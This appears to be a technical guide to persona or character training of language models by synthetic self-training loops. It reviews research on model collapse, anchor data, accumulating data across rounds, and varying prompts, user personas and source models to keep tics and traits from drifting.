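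Still, 10% worked better here than the tic example would suggest, probably because the loop had no judge. Without selection, the balanced text only has to outweigh GPT-2's own leaning, so even a small share keeps drawing the model back towards the middle. This result doesn't support recommending 10% for loops that include a reward or ranking step.

The outcome was different in the second experiment, where the researchers started the loop on articles from centre-leaning outlets and again kept 10% of the real articles in each round. Keeping the real articles prevented the text from breaking down, but the share of centre-leaning output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The researchers did not test accumulation in this setup.

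The real articles leaned the same way as the model, so mixing them in could only push the model further in that direction. In the formula above, with no selection and an entirely centre-leaning anchor, a 10% share of anchor data would by itself raise a rate of 72.9% to about 91% in ten rounds. The experiment therefore can't separate growth caused by the loop from growth caused by the anchor, and it doesn't show that anchor data fails. The equivalent mistake in character training would be to anchor a cheerful assistant with greeting-card verses, which would keep it fluent but make it more cheerful every round.

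The Holistic AI paper's conclusions also changed between versions. The first version, from October 2024, reported that both controls worked well against bias and collapse, and even reduced the bias. The abstract of the version published in December 2025 instead emphasises that bias can keep growing after a developer has dealt with collapse. Citing the early version for the claim that 10% human data is enough leaves out this less favourable result.

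Overtraining a model requires no extra human text, but it is not a substitute for anchor data. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 for five times as long as usual, so that it nearly memorised its data and reproduced the proportions in it more closely. This cut the final count of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model became far worse at predicting new text. When Holistic AI used the same method on political bias, it helped only in the early generations, and the articles deteriorated faster than they did without any remedy.

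### Comparing human and self-written biographies

Proskurina and colleagues studied gender bias in a model trained on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. After the first round of training, the gender gap was 13.2. One copy of the model then trained on the same biographies for four more rounds, and its gap stayed between 11.3 and 12.6. Another copy trained on its own continuations of human-written openings, and its gap had reached 20.4 after the same number of rounds.

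Repeated training on human text did not widen the gap, which is good evidence that the source of the text mattered. But this doesn't show how much human text a developer should use, because Proskurina and colleagues tested all-human data but never varied the share of whole human biographies in a mixture.

The bias grew even though the model wrote, on average, only about 52% of the text in the self-written biographies. Each biography began with 30 tokens from a real one, but the model still wrote the end, where its habits could appear. A developer who counted human words could therefore mistake nearly half of this loop's data for anchor data. The same mistake is possible with conversations between a person and an assistant. If people write the questions and the model writes all the answers, none of the text the model learns to produce is human-written.

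Five rounds of training on the same human-written biographies also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 42.1 to 34.6. The copy that trained on its own continuations scored 33.8 after the same number of rounds, so most of the loss seems to come from repeated training on a small, narrow dataset, whoever wrote it. Taori and Hashimoto assumed that people supply new examples in every round, which isn't the case when a developer reuses one small anchor set. Fresh or varied anchor text should be safer than the same few thousand examples each time.

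A falling bias score can mean that a model has become less capable rather than less biased. In another run, where the model wrote biographies from scratch after seeing three human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then returned to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's knowledge score was 24.6, about what random guessing would achieve on a test with four options. The gap may have narrowed because the model had become worse at recognising anyone's profession. Similarly, a persona trait could appear to return to normal because the assistant had stopped writing coherent answers.

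### Choosing and checking the anchor text

The developer should first score a sample of the anchor text for the trait, using the same judge and scale as for the seed model, and count the tics that the pilot found. Anchor text that scores well below the seed model will weaken the character, while text that scores above the seed model will strengthen it, as in the centre-leaning experiment. The most useful text has few tics and roughly the intended rate of the trait, and it may have to come from writers working in character.

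Then the developer should train a copy of the model on the anchor text alone, because a model doesn't always reproduce the balance of its data. In the first version of the Holistic AI paper, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning before any fine-tuning, and 54.5% were after it trained on the evenly divided human articles. The model of Proskurina and colleagues had a gender gap of 10.3 before training on any of the biographies and 13.2 after one round on human-written ones. In both cases, human text made the bias worse before the loop began. If an assistant becomes more sarcastic after training only on the anchor, a larger share of the same text is unlikely to help.

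With those two results and an estimate of the selection factor, the developer can pick a starting share. For a tic, the share should be comfortably above 1 − 1/w. For a trait, the share matters less than the trait's rate in the anchor text, because even a small share of badly matched text slowly removes the character, while a large share preserves it if the text is well matched. A second pilot with the anchor data should run longer than the first, because the 20% example looked successful for ten rounds while the tic was still growing.

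The last check is whether people actually wrote the text. This concern is older than chatbots. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking their translation system's output because they feared the system would end up training on its own translations. Ferbach and colleagues note that a widely used collection of web images already contains generated ones. Forum posts, reviews and freelance work from recent years may include text from an assistant, possibly an earlier version of the model being trained.

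Model-written text mislabeled as human reduces the real human share without changing the share the developer has recorded. In the tic example, 40% human text held the tic to 3.5%. If a quarter of that text had come from the same loop, after the same kind of selection, the true share would be 30%, just below the threshold, and the tic would settle at about 14%. Text from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is much less likely to have this problem. For newer material, the developer can commission writers directly, ask to see their drafts, and search the results for the tics that the pilot found. If "kitchen magic" is as common in the supposedly human recipes as in the assistant's own, the writers have probably been using the assistant.

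## Accumulating data across rounds instead of replacing it

A developer has to pay for fresh anchor text in every round but already owns the data from earlier rounds. Accumulation trains the model on the data from all rounds instead of only the newest, so the original transcripts stay in the training set, although their share of it shrinks.

Nearly all the research on accumulation is about model collapse, and none of it measures a persona. Arithmetic is the best guide for traits and tics, and it suggests that accumulation greatly slows their growth but doesn't stop it. Accumulation also makes a character harder to revise.

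### Three versions and what they cost

Suppose a developer starts with 12,000 transcripts, the number Open Character Training generates for one persona, and runs ten rounds that each add 12,000 more. Full accumulation trains on the whole pool in every round. Sampled accumulation stores the whole pool but trains each round on 12,000 transcripts drawn from it at random. A third version keeps only the original transcripts and those from the latest round.

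| | Transcripts stored at round ten | Transcripts trained on in round ten | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 12,000 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| Full accumulation | 132,000 | 132,000 | 780,000 |
| Sampled accumulation | 132,000 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| Original plus latest | 24,000 | 24,000 | 240,000 |

Full accumulation takes 6.5 times as much training compute as replacement over the ten rounds, and eleven times as much in the tenth round. Storage hardly matters, because the full pool would hold about 88 million tokens, or a few hundred megabytes of text.

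### The experiments behind accumulation

In most early work on model collapse, newly generated text replaced the earlier training data each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked whether the models got worse because they trained on generated text or because the researchers had discarded the original data. They trained small language models, a GPT-2 with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12 to 125 million, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model trained either on that collection alone or on the original stories and all the collections generated so far.

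When each round's data replaced the last, every model became worse at predicting the original stories, and by the eighth round the largest model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the data accumulated instead, the models' predictions stayed as good or improved. The larger training set alone doesn't explain the difference, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers let the replacement data grow to the same size but kept it entirely synthetic.

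GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so the "real" data in these experiments was also model-written. This makes the experiments more relevant to character training, where the original transcripts usually come from a model. Keeping the first dataset protected the later models, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it.

Accumulation worked less well for images. A model that generated faces still got worse, though more slowly than under replacement. Its faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. A persona might lose minor traits in the same way, and an average score for the whole character could stay high after a rare trait disappeared.

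### Why the error stops growing

The mathematics is easiest to follow with a model that learns a single number, such as average reply length. In each round, the model generates a batch of replies whose lengths vary around its current estimate, and the next model takes the average of those lengths as its own estimate. Because the batch is finite, its average differs from the current estimate by a small random amount.

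When each round's data replaces the previous round's, the next model matches the average of the new data, including all of its error. The errors from each round are independent, so their variances add, and after n models the expected squared error is n times that of the first.

Under accumulation, the nth model averages n batches. The first n − 1 of them average out to the previous estimate, and only the newest contains the new miss, so the estimate moves by 1/n of it. Squaring that gives a contribution of 1/n² to the expected squared error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data:

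replacement: E · n

accumulation: E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here E is the error of the first model, which trained only on real data. The sum of the 1/n² terms is 1.25 after two models and 1.55 after ten, and it approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, as the number of models grows. The error therefore stays below 1.645E however many rounds the developer runs.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) proves that the same limit holds for a large family of statistical models when each batch is large. This limit means that, after any number of rounds under accumulation, a model is at least as accurate as one trained on about 61% of the original data. Under replacement, the tenth model is only as accurate as one trained on 10% of that data.

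Accumulating data also preserves variety. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) derived the eventual variance of a bell curve that is refitted each round to all the samples so far. The curve keeps about 98% of its original variance with 100 samples per round, and about 84% with ten. If each round's samples replace the earlier ones, the variance falls to zero.

### Training on a fixed-size sample

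Kazdan and colleagues also ran the closest experiment to character training. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 instruction-following examples, then continued for ten rounds. The models got worse at predicting the real answers when each round's data replaced the earlier data, but not when all the data accumulated.

They tested sampled accumulation in five settings, including instruction fine-tuning and pretraining on TinyStories. It always did better than replacement and worse than full accumulation, and the error usually levelled off. Dey and Donoho simulated a simple version for 100 rounds and saw a similar plateau, although they couldn't tell whether the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet proved a limit for this version.

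Old generated text isn't always worth keeping, however. In a separate experiment with the 2-billion-parameter model, Kazdan and colleagues found that adding about a thousand synthetic examples helped when there were at most 1,024 real ones. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic ones nearly always made the model worse at predicting real answers. A developer who already has several thousand good human-written transcripts may therefore get a worse model by adding generated text to them.

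### Whether accumulation "avoids collapse" depends on the definition

Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed only if its error keeps rising. A model whose error settles at 1.6 times its starting level has not collapsed by their definition, but it has by stricter ones. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the public alarm about model collapse to such differences in definition. In one well-known experiment, a language model's error rose, fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting level. The researchers still called this collapse because later models wrote text that the original never would have.

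*Context Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical example of the same problem. When a loop refits a bell curve to new samples each round, the curve's distance from the original almost surely converges, so by one definition the loop does not collapse. But the curve's variance shrinks to zero unless the number of samples per round grows faster than linearly, and another definition counts that as collapse. Fitting the curve to all the samples so far prevents this loss of variance, even if each round adds only a constant number of new samples.

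Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that rising error is unlikely in future models, partly because people don't delete existing internet data after training a model. They consider the loss of rare cases a real danger but say that, to their knowledge, no one has worked out how accumulation affects it. Their point about internet data doesn't apply to character training, where a developer can easily discard old transcripts. Roe and colleagues discarded theirs in their fine-tuning loops and still saw planted traits grow only rarely, so replacement alone isn't enough to make a trait grow.

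Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, recommend accumulating data but also limiting the share that is synthetic. They suggest limits of 30–50% for instruction-following models, 60–90% for low-risk creative work and 10% for safety-critical reasoning, but cite no experiment for these figures. If a developer adds no new human text and each round adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start, the synthetic share reaches 50% after one round, 67% after two and 91% after ten. Following both recommendations therefore requires new human text in every round, although the proofs above suggest that limiting collapse alone does not.

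### A judge's preference doesn't average out

The π²/6 result depends on the errors being random. One batch makes the replies slightly too long and another slightly too short, so the errors partly cancel. A judge that favors long replies causes an error in the same direction every time, so those errors don't cancel.

Suppose the push is one point per round. With replacement, the model receives the full push each round, so the total is 10 points after ten rounds and 100 after a hundred. With accumulation, the first generated batch is half the pool, the next a third and the next a quarter, so the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, or 2.0 points after ten rounds and 4.2 after a hundred. This total grows very slowly, but unlike the sum of 1/n², it has no upper limit.

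The proofs about accumulation don't cover the growth of persona traits. Dey and Donoho assume that the training method is unbiased and that every generated example enters the pool. Gerstgrasser and colleagues treat amplified artifacts as separate from rising error, and leave human filtering of the data to future work. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that a biased training method speeds up collapse. Zhang and colleagues also credit accumulation with reducing collapse, but treat growing bias as a different problem. Holistic AI ran the main test of accumulation on a bias, and found that it worked about as well as keeping 10% of the real articles, in a loop without a judge.

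### The same tic under accumulation

The tic formula from the previous section can show what happens when a judge favours a phrase. Let q be the tic's share of the pool, t the number of equal batches in the pool and w the selection factor. If the model reproduces the pool exactly and the developer adds no new human text, the share after the next round is

q′ = [ t · q + wq / (1 − q + wq) ] / (t + 1)

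With the same 1% tic and selection factor of 1.5, the original batch pulls the first round's 1.49% down to 1.25%.

| Rounds | Replacement | Full or sampled accumulation | Original plus latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 37% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 97% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 6.9% | 1.9% |

The two kinds of accumulation share a column because a random sample contains the tic about as often as the pool does. If 2.5% of the pool's transcripts contain the tic, a sample of 12,000 would include about 300 of them, give or take 17. Sampling therefore adds random error but hardly any extra drift, and it uses no more compute than replacement.

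While the tic is rare, replacement multiplies its share by w in every round, which is exponential growth. Accumulation multiplies it by only

1 + (w − 1) / (t + 1)

and this factor gets closer to 1 as the pool grows. Multiplying these factors together gives growth roughly in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power w − 1. For a selection factor of 1.5 the power is one half, so the tic grows like a square root, and the developer must run about four times as many rounds for it to double. With a factor of 2 it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and with a factor of 3 in proportion to their square.

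The tic would still take over eventually, but few developers will run thousands of rounds. For those who run ten rounds, holding a tic to 2.5% instead of 37% may be enough.

Keeping only the original data and the latest round works even better in this example, because the original transcripts always make up half the training data. That share of anchor data is above the one-third threshold for a selection factor of 1.5. The advantage disappears with a stronger judge. At a selection factor of 3, the tic reaches 23% after ten rounds, compared with 17% under full accumulation.

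Accumulation also works alongside new human text. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a loop that adds some real data to the pool each round without marking which data is real. They proved that any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings the estimate back to the truth, although progress is very slow when most of each batch is generated.

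Their proof doesn't include a judge. When there is one, the share of human text determines the level the tic eventually reaches, and accumulating data changes how fast it gets there. With 20% human text, for example, accumulation would hold the tic to 1.9% after ten rounds instead of 10%, but the tic would still rise toward 41%.

Unlike adding ordinary human text, accumulating data across rounds doesn't weaken a trait that the developer wants. If 60% of the original transcripts are warm and no judge favours warmth, the pool stays 60% warm. If a judge favours warmth by a factor of 1.5, the share of warm answers rises to 76% after ten rounds, compared with 99% if each round's data replaces the previous data.

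These figures are for supervised fine-tuning with a restart in every round. A model that carries its weights forward has already trained on the old transcripts, so training on them again may have a different effect. None of the accumulation experiments above used DPO.

### Old transcripts preserve the old persona

Developers often change their minds about a character. Suppose that after ten rounds a developer decides that users dislike the cooking assistant's teasing and rewrites its constitution to make it gentle. The pool already contains 132,000 transcripts in the old style. After one round under the new constitution, gentle transcripts make up 8% of the pool. They reach half after eleven rounds and 90% after 99.

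When data accumulates across rounds, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool than the one before. This slows the growth of a tic, but it also slows a deliberate revision, because the training procedure treats both kinds of change the same way.

In the meantime the assistant may switch between the two manners. Someone who asks about a collapsed soufflé might get a joke at their expense one day and kind reassurance the next. Either answer would look fine on its own, so checking answers one at a time could miss the problem. A developer would have to ask the same questions many times and see whether the answers fall into two groups.

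Sampled accumulation has the same problem, because the sample reflects the pool. If the developer keeps only the original data and the latest round, the new manner makes up half of the training data at once, but its share can't rise above half until the developer replaces the original transcripts. The developer would have to replace only those 12,000 transcripts.

### Down-weighting and relabelling old rounds

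One remedy is to give older rounds less weight. For example, the developer could give half of the training weight to the newest round and the other half to everything older. The gentle manner would then make up 50% of the weighted data after one round, 75% after two and 94% after four.

But old data can't do much to limit a tic if it gets little weight. Under this scheme, the tic in the earlier example reaches 8.5% after ten rounds, more than three times its level under equal weighting, and its early growth is exponential again, at about 25% per round. The developer could avoid most of this extra growth by down-weighting old rounds only after a revision, then returning to equal weights once the model has adopted the new manner.

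Relabelling keeps the old transcripts but marks which persona each one shows. The developer could add a line such as "earlier persona, version 1" to the system prompt of every old transcript and leave the new ones unmarked. If the model learns the distinction, it should use the new manner when it sees no label. However, it might also learn that the low rate of "kitchen magic" belongs to the old version, and the old transcripts would then do less to keep the phrase rare in the new version.

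No one seems to have tested either remedy on a persona. Dey and Donoho's framework allows a different weight for every example, so it could predict how down-weighting affects random error. However, they worked through only equal weights, replacement and random sampling. Xie and Hu recommend giving rare examples more weight to preserve variety, regardless of which persona those examples show.

A simpler option is to remove only what conflicts with the revision. If the developer has changed only the teasing, they can drop the transcripts that contain it and keep the rest. This requires knowing where each transcript came from. Xie and Hu advise recording the sampling settings, filters and model generation behind all synthetic data, and a developer who trains a character should also record the version of the constitution. With those records, the developer can store every transcript and choose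 which ones to sample in each round.

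## Varying prompts, personas and source models

Accumulating data slows the spread of a tic through the pool, but each new batch can still contain the same phrase thousands of times. A developer can reduce that repetition during generation by varying the user's request, the identity of the simulated user, the format and length of the conversation, or the model that writes the answers.

| What changes | How to change it | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
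|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Collect real questions on many subjects | Phrases that one question tends to draw out | Habits that appear whatever the question |
| Simulated user | Give each user an age, a job and a reason for asking | Answers pitched at one imagined reader | Favourite openings and metaphors |
| Format and length | Mix short answers, long conversations and other kinds of writing | Stock openings, closings and templates | Favourite words |
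| Model writing the answers | Divide the requests at random among several models | Tics peculiar to one model | Tics that the models share |

Most of the evidence concerns variety in text from ordinary assistants or role-playing models. None of the studies below follows a persona trait through repeated rounds of training.

### Real questions and reworded questions

Open Character Training samples ten reflective prompts 1,000 times each. Asking 10,000 different questions once each would take about as much compute, and no single question could fill the data with the stock phrases it elicits. The main difficulty is finding 10,000 questions that really differ.

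Model-written questions tend to resemble one another. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compared two sets of human-written instructions with two sets that models wrote by imagining what various people might ask. A compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more, shrank the human-written sets by factors of about 2.5 and 2.6, and the model-written sets by 2.8 and 3.2. Long phrases also recurred more often in the model-written sets.

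Real requests are therefore a better starting point. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 26,070 open-ended questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and sorted them into 17 categories. A developer who compared the cooking assistant's data with a list like this might find thousands of requests for recipes but no hypothetical questions.

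Rewording the same question does less to vary the answers. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of 100 questions from each of their models. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity of each pair of answers, with 1 meaning the embeddings match. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and question. Answers to paraphrased versions of a question still had some word-for-word overlap.

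Part of that similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the data and found that even answers to the same question that expressed different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of those pairs above 0.8. The original analysis used answers to unrelated questions as its baseline, and these score about 0.11, so almost anything looks repetitive in comparison. Some excess similarity remained, since pairs of answers to the same question passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. A developer who measures variety with embeddings should therefore compare two batches of answers to the same requests.

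Schaeffer and colleagues also tested rewording by asking 15 recent models for metaphors about 12 topics in six ways. With a plain request for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. In other wordings, they told the models to write as a poet with startling imagery, or to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. Across all topics, the most effective rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%.

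However, the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, and the share of answers that fitted no category roughly doubled. Rewording the prompt seems to make the model's favourite idea less common without reliably producing alternatives. It can also change the character, since an assistant with the persona of a warm cook may stop sounding like one when told to write like a startling poet. Telling the model to avoid its usual metaphor is less risky, but the developer should still score the trait afterwards.

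These results don't show that people would be more original, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Changing who is asking

In much of this research, "persona" means the person a model pretends to be. An assistant in character training has to keep one character, so the user's identity should vary instead.

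*OpenCharacter* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that a developer can adapt. The researchers took about 20,000 one-line descriptions of invented people from Persona Hub, a public collection of 200,000, and used GPT-4o to expand each into a profile with a name, age, birthplace, appearance, experience and personality. A model then answered each question as three randomly chosen characters.

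For character training, the developer would use the profiles to write the questions instead. A student with one saucepan would ask about soup differently from a retired bus driver who has just started cooking for himself. The assistant then answers both in its own character, but expresses its warmth about different things because the users differ.

Evidence is mixed on whether invented personas make a model's text more varied. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, found that personas increased variety on most measures, but the texts were short abusive comments written to test content filters. Kambhatla and colleagues tested a use closer to an assistant's, with 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas for the model to answer as. They counted how often long phrases recurred across different answers, so a lower score in this table means less repetition.

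| | No persona | Detailed persona | No persona, length limit | Detailed persona, length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.89 | 2.50 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Personas increased the repetition of long phrases for Llama, even though some other measures of variety improved, but reduced it for DeepSeek. Human answers to the same prompts scored 0.55.

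Detailed personas were no better than short ones. "A PR manager" worked about as well as a full clause about the manager's experience with influencers, so a developer can skip long biographies. The persona also mattered less when the prompt was long. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions override the persona, although the correlation was modest. If the same holds for simulated users, a line of biography above a long, fixed question may have little effect, so the persona should shape the question itself.

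### Changing the format and length

The length limit in the table reduced repetition far more than the personas did. When the researchers told the model to stay within roughly the length of the human answer to the same prompt, Llama's repetition score fell from 1.89 to 0.52. Part of the drop comes from shorter answers having less room for stock phrases, but a model trained on these answers will still copy fewer stock phrases.

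Giving every answer the same length limit would create a new habit, so a developer should vary the limit with the request. A question about oven temperature needs a sentence, while someone planning their first dinner party may welcome a page. Adding personas doesn't guarantee this variety, as DeepSeek's answers varied less in length with personas than without them.

Self-conversation changes the format more thoroughly. In one example from Open Character Training, two sarcastic assistants discussed watching paint dry in extreme detail. Maiya and colleagues report that these conversations were more varied than the reflections, and that this variety led to better writing after fine-tuning and made model collapse less severe.

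A plausible reason for the difference is that all answers to one reflective prompt start from the same place, while a small difference in the first turn of a conversation can change the next nine turns. But no published ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed, supports the claim about collapse. The researchers compared models trained with and without the whole introspective stage, which includes both kinds of text. They left the effects of the data's amount, diversity and source to later work.

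A developer could run the missing comparison by training three copies of the same model on equal amounts of text, one on reflections, one on conversations and one on a mixture. If the copy trained on conversations repeats itself less and keeps the trait at the same strength, the format caused the improvement. Equal amounts matter because the original dataset contained five times as many reflections as conversations.

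Training data in an unusual format needs a label. When Maiya and colleagues trained a model on its conversations with itself, they kept a system prompt telling it that it was talking to a copy of itself. Without such a label, the assistant might learn to treat an ordinary user as another AI.

### Using several models to write the answers

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, ran the most direct test of using several source models. They took about 13,500 questions from Dolly, a public dataset of human-written questions and answers, and prepared three kinds of training set. The first kept the human answers. In the second, a single Llama 3.1 model answered every question. In the third, they split the questions randomly into four equal parts and had a different model answer each part. For the small models, these were Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Falcon. All three kinds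 of set had the same questions and the same number of answers.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on these sets. When a set's only source was the model being fine-tuned, this was one round of self-training.

Before any fine-tuning, the human answers scored 89.2 for lexical diversity and the synthetic answers scored 79.6. The score measures how little a single answer repeats its own words and short phrases, with 100 meaning no repetition. The synthetic answers averaged 243 tokens and the human answers 79. Longer answers have more room for repetition, so the gap probably overstates how much more varied people's wording is.

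The next table shows what happened after fine-tuning. For the 70B model, it uses the results from source models of similar size.

| | Original model | One source | Four sources | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B:** predictability of its answers (perplexity) | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 2.68 |
| Perplexity on human answers | 8.33 | 11.04 | 6.88 | 4.34 |
| Lexical diversity within answers | 75.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
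| Lexical diversity across answers | 55.1 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 52.1 |
| Self-preference | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| **70B:** predictability of its answers (perplexity) | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 2.41 |
| Perplexity on human answers | 5.94 | 5.86 | 4.42 | 3.68 |
| Lexical diversity within answers | 78.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 80.6 |
| Lexical diversity across answers | 58.4 | 55.1 | 58.9 | 61.5 |
| Self-preference | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

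Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so 1 means perfect prediction. The first row for each model gives the original Llama's perplexity on the fine-tuned model's answers. Training on one source made the answers more predictable than before, a sign that the model's range had narrowed, while training on four sources made them less predictable. Llama predicts text from other models less accurately, so some of the increase in perplexity may mean only that the answers had started to sound like Qwen or Gemma.

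Perplexity on human answers is better evidence, since it measures how well the fine-tuned model predicts answers that people wrote and that it hasn't seen. One round of training on its own answers made the 8B model worse at this, raising its perplexity from 8.33 to 11.04. Training on a mixture of answers from four sources lowered it to 6.88, so the mixture was a better substitute for human text than Llama's answers alone.

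Diversity across answers is the most relevant measure for tics. By this measure, four sources helped the 70B model, but the 8B model scored slightly lower with four sources than with one. Even human answers didn't help the 8B model. Schaffelder and Gatt calculated these scores from samples of only 100 answers, so small differences may be noise. Variety of meaning hardly changed in any condition.

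A model's preference for its own text matters when it also judges its training data. The researchers showed each model pairs of news summaries and measured how much it favoured the original Llama's summaries over other models'. Every kind of fine-tuning reduced the preference, and fine-tuning on human answers reduced it most. But when the models rated summaries one at a time, the preference nearly disappeared for the 70B model and was small for the 8B model.

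In a loop with several source models, a judge with this preference would keep too many answers from its own family and undo the even split. The developer can prevent this by selecting the best answers from each source separately. If the other three models stay fixed from round to round, their answers work like anchor data for any phrase they don't use. These answers make up three-quarters of the batch, so by the threshold given earlier, they should keep a rare phrase from growing more common unless its selection factor is above 4.

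Mixing source models doesn't remove phrases that all of them use. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers. When they asked for a description of an iPhone case collection, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Even a mix of 15 models would still produce metaphors that compare time to a river. A developer should therefore count how often the tics found in the pilot appear in each candidate model's answers before paying for a second or third source.

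Adding sources can also affect safety. Under attack with jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, the 8B model gave seriously harmful answers 66% of the time after training on one source and 59% after training on four. For the 70B model trained on answers from the largest models, the rate was instead higher with four sources (51%) than with one (30%). Training on human answers also raised the 8B model's rate on plain harmful requests from 1% to 47%.

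Schaffelder and Gatt tested one round of supervised fine-tuning on single questions, using models without personas. They note that four sources differ in style and safety training as well as number, so the results can't isolate the effect of diversity. Their experiment supports using several sources to limit the narrowing of a model's output, but it doesn't show whether a trait would grow more slowly over repeated rounds.

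### What several writers do to one character

Each source model has its own style. Maiya and colleagues gave their three models pairs of traits, told them to adopt one from each pair without naming it, and used another model to identify which they had chosen. Before character training, Qwen leaned towards methodical and formal traits, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was more excitable and enthusiastic.

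If these models all wrote training answers for the cooking assistant, a user with a sunken cake might get a numbered list of reassurances, a chatty aside or many exclamation marks. All three answers could score 60 for warmth. A model trained on the mixture would probably switch between these styles, as it might after a change of constitution, and a check of average warmth wouldn't detect the switching.

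The developer should at least divide the requests among the source models at random, as Schaffelder and Gatt did. If Qwen wrote all the answers about food safety and Gemma wrote all those about birthday cakes, the assistant could learn a separate personality for each subject.

Giving every source model the same constitution should make their personas more similar. After Maiya and colleagues trained three models to be loving, the average correlation between the models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. But all three were trained on answers from the same teacher model, so the constitution may not account for all of the increase.

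Another option is to have one model rewrite the answers from all the sources to fit the constitution. Its prompt would contain the constitution, the original answer and instructions to keep the content and change only the manner. This should produce a more even character, but every training example would carry the rewriting model's habits. If that model often writes "kitchen magic", for example, the phrase can appear in answers that began with Qwen, Gemma or Falcon.

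Rewriting may also remove most of what the extra models contributed, because it changes wording and style. In Schaffelder and Gatt's training data, the models' answers were about equally varied in meaning, so the benefit of mixing them may have come mainly from differences in wording and style.

There is some evidence that rewriting also lowers quality. Wang and colleagues used the same model and questions to rewrite existing answers in character and to write new ones. On a five-point role-playing test, the model trained on rewritten answers scored 4.37 and the one trained on new answers scored 4.66. They suspect the original answers were poor, so better originals might narrow the gap. They still recommend rewriting when the facts of the original must be kept.

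A compromise is to have each source model write in character from the constitution, then score the answers for the trait and rewrite only those that miss the target. The models can take turns rewriting, so that no single model's style spreads through the whole dataset. The developer should also have people read samples from each source side by side, because they may notice clashing styles that a trait score misses.

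### Including requests where the trait should be absent

Varying the context can teach a model to show a trait everywhere. Suppose the training examples show an assistant joking with students, accountants and grandparents, in short replies and long conversations, on topics from cooking to tax. The wording differs each time, so the model doesn't learn to repeat any one joke. But joking is the only thing all the examples share, so the model may learn to joke with everyone.

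For an intended trait, this is partly what the developer wants, since a character that appears only in answers about recipes isn't consistent. But it becomes a problem when someone asks the same assistant for help feeding 40 people after a funeral. The constitution for the humorous persona that Maiya and colleagues trained included instructions to use levity even on serious topics, so the training data would encourage a joke here too.

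The remedy is to include requests where the trait should be faint or absent, with answers that show the right restraint. The developer can start by listing situations where the trait would be unwelcome, such as grief, injury, fear or a request for a plain answer. The constitution should describe these exceptions, because the model that writes the answers works from it.

Pairs of similar requests make the distinction clearer. "My soufflé collapsed, what went wrong?" can have a playful answer, while "My soufflé collapsed and it was for my mother's wake, what went wrong?" should get the same advice without the joke. Both requests have the same subject, so the model has to learn from the user's situation. The set also needs requests that only sound serious, such as "this recipe is killing me", or the assistant may become solemn whenever certain words appear.

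DPO needs particular care because if the teacher jokes in every chosen answer, every pair rewards joking. For the request about the wake, the developer should choose the restrained answer and reject the joke.

A small number of these examples may be enough, provided the model learns to treat the two situations separately. Suppose the assistant jokes in 3% of its answers to distressed users, each round replaces the last, and a judge favours jokes by a factor of 1.5. By the earlier formula, the rate would reach 64% after ten rounds. If saved answers without jokes made up 40% of the training answers to distressed users, the rate would instead fall to about 1%. If distressed users sent a tenth of the requests, those saved answers would make up only 4% of the whole dataset.

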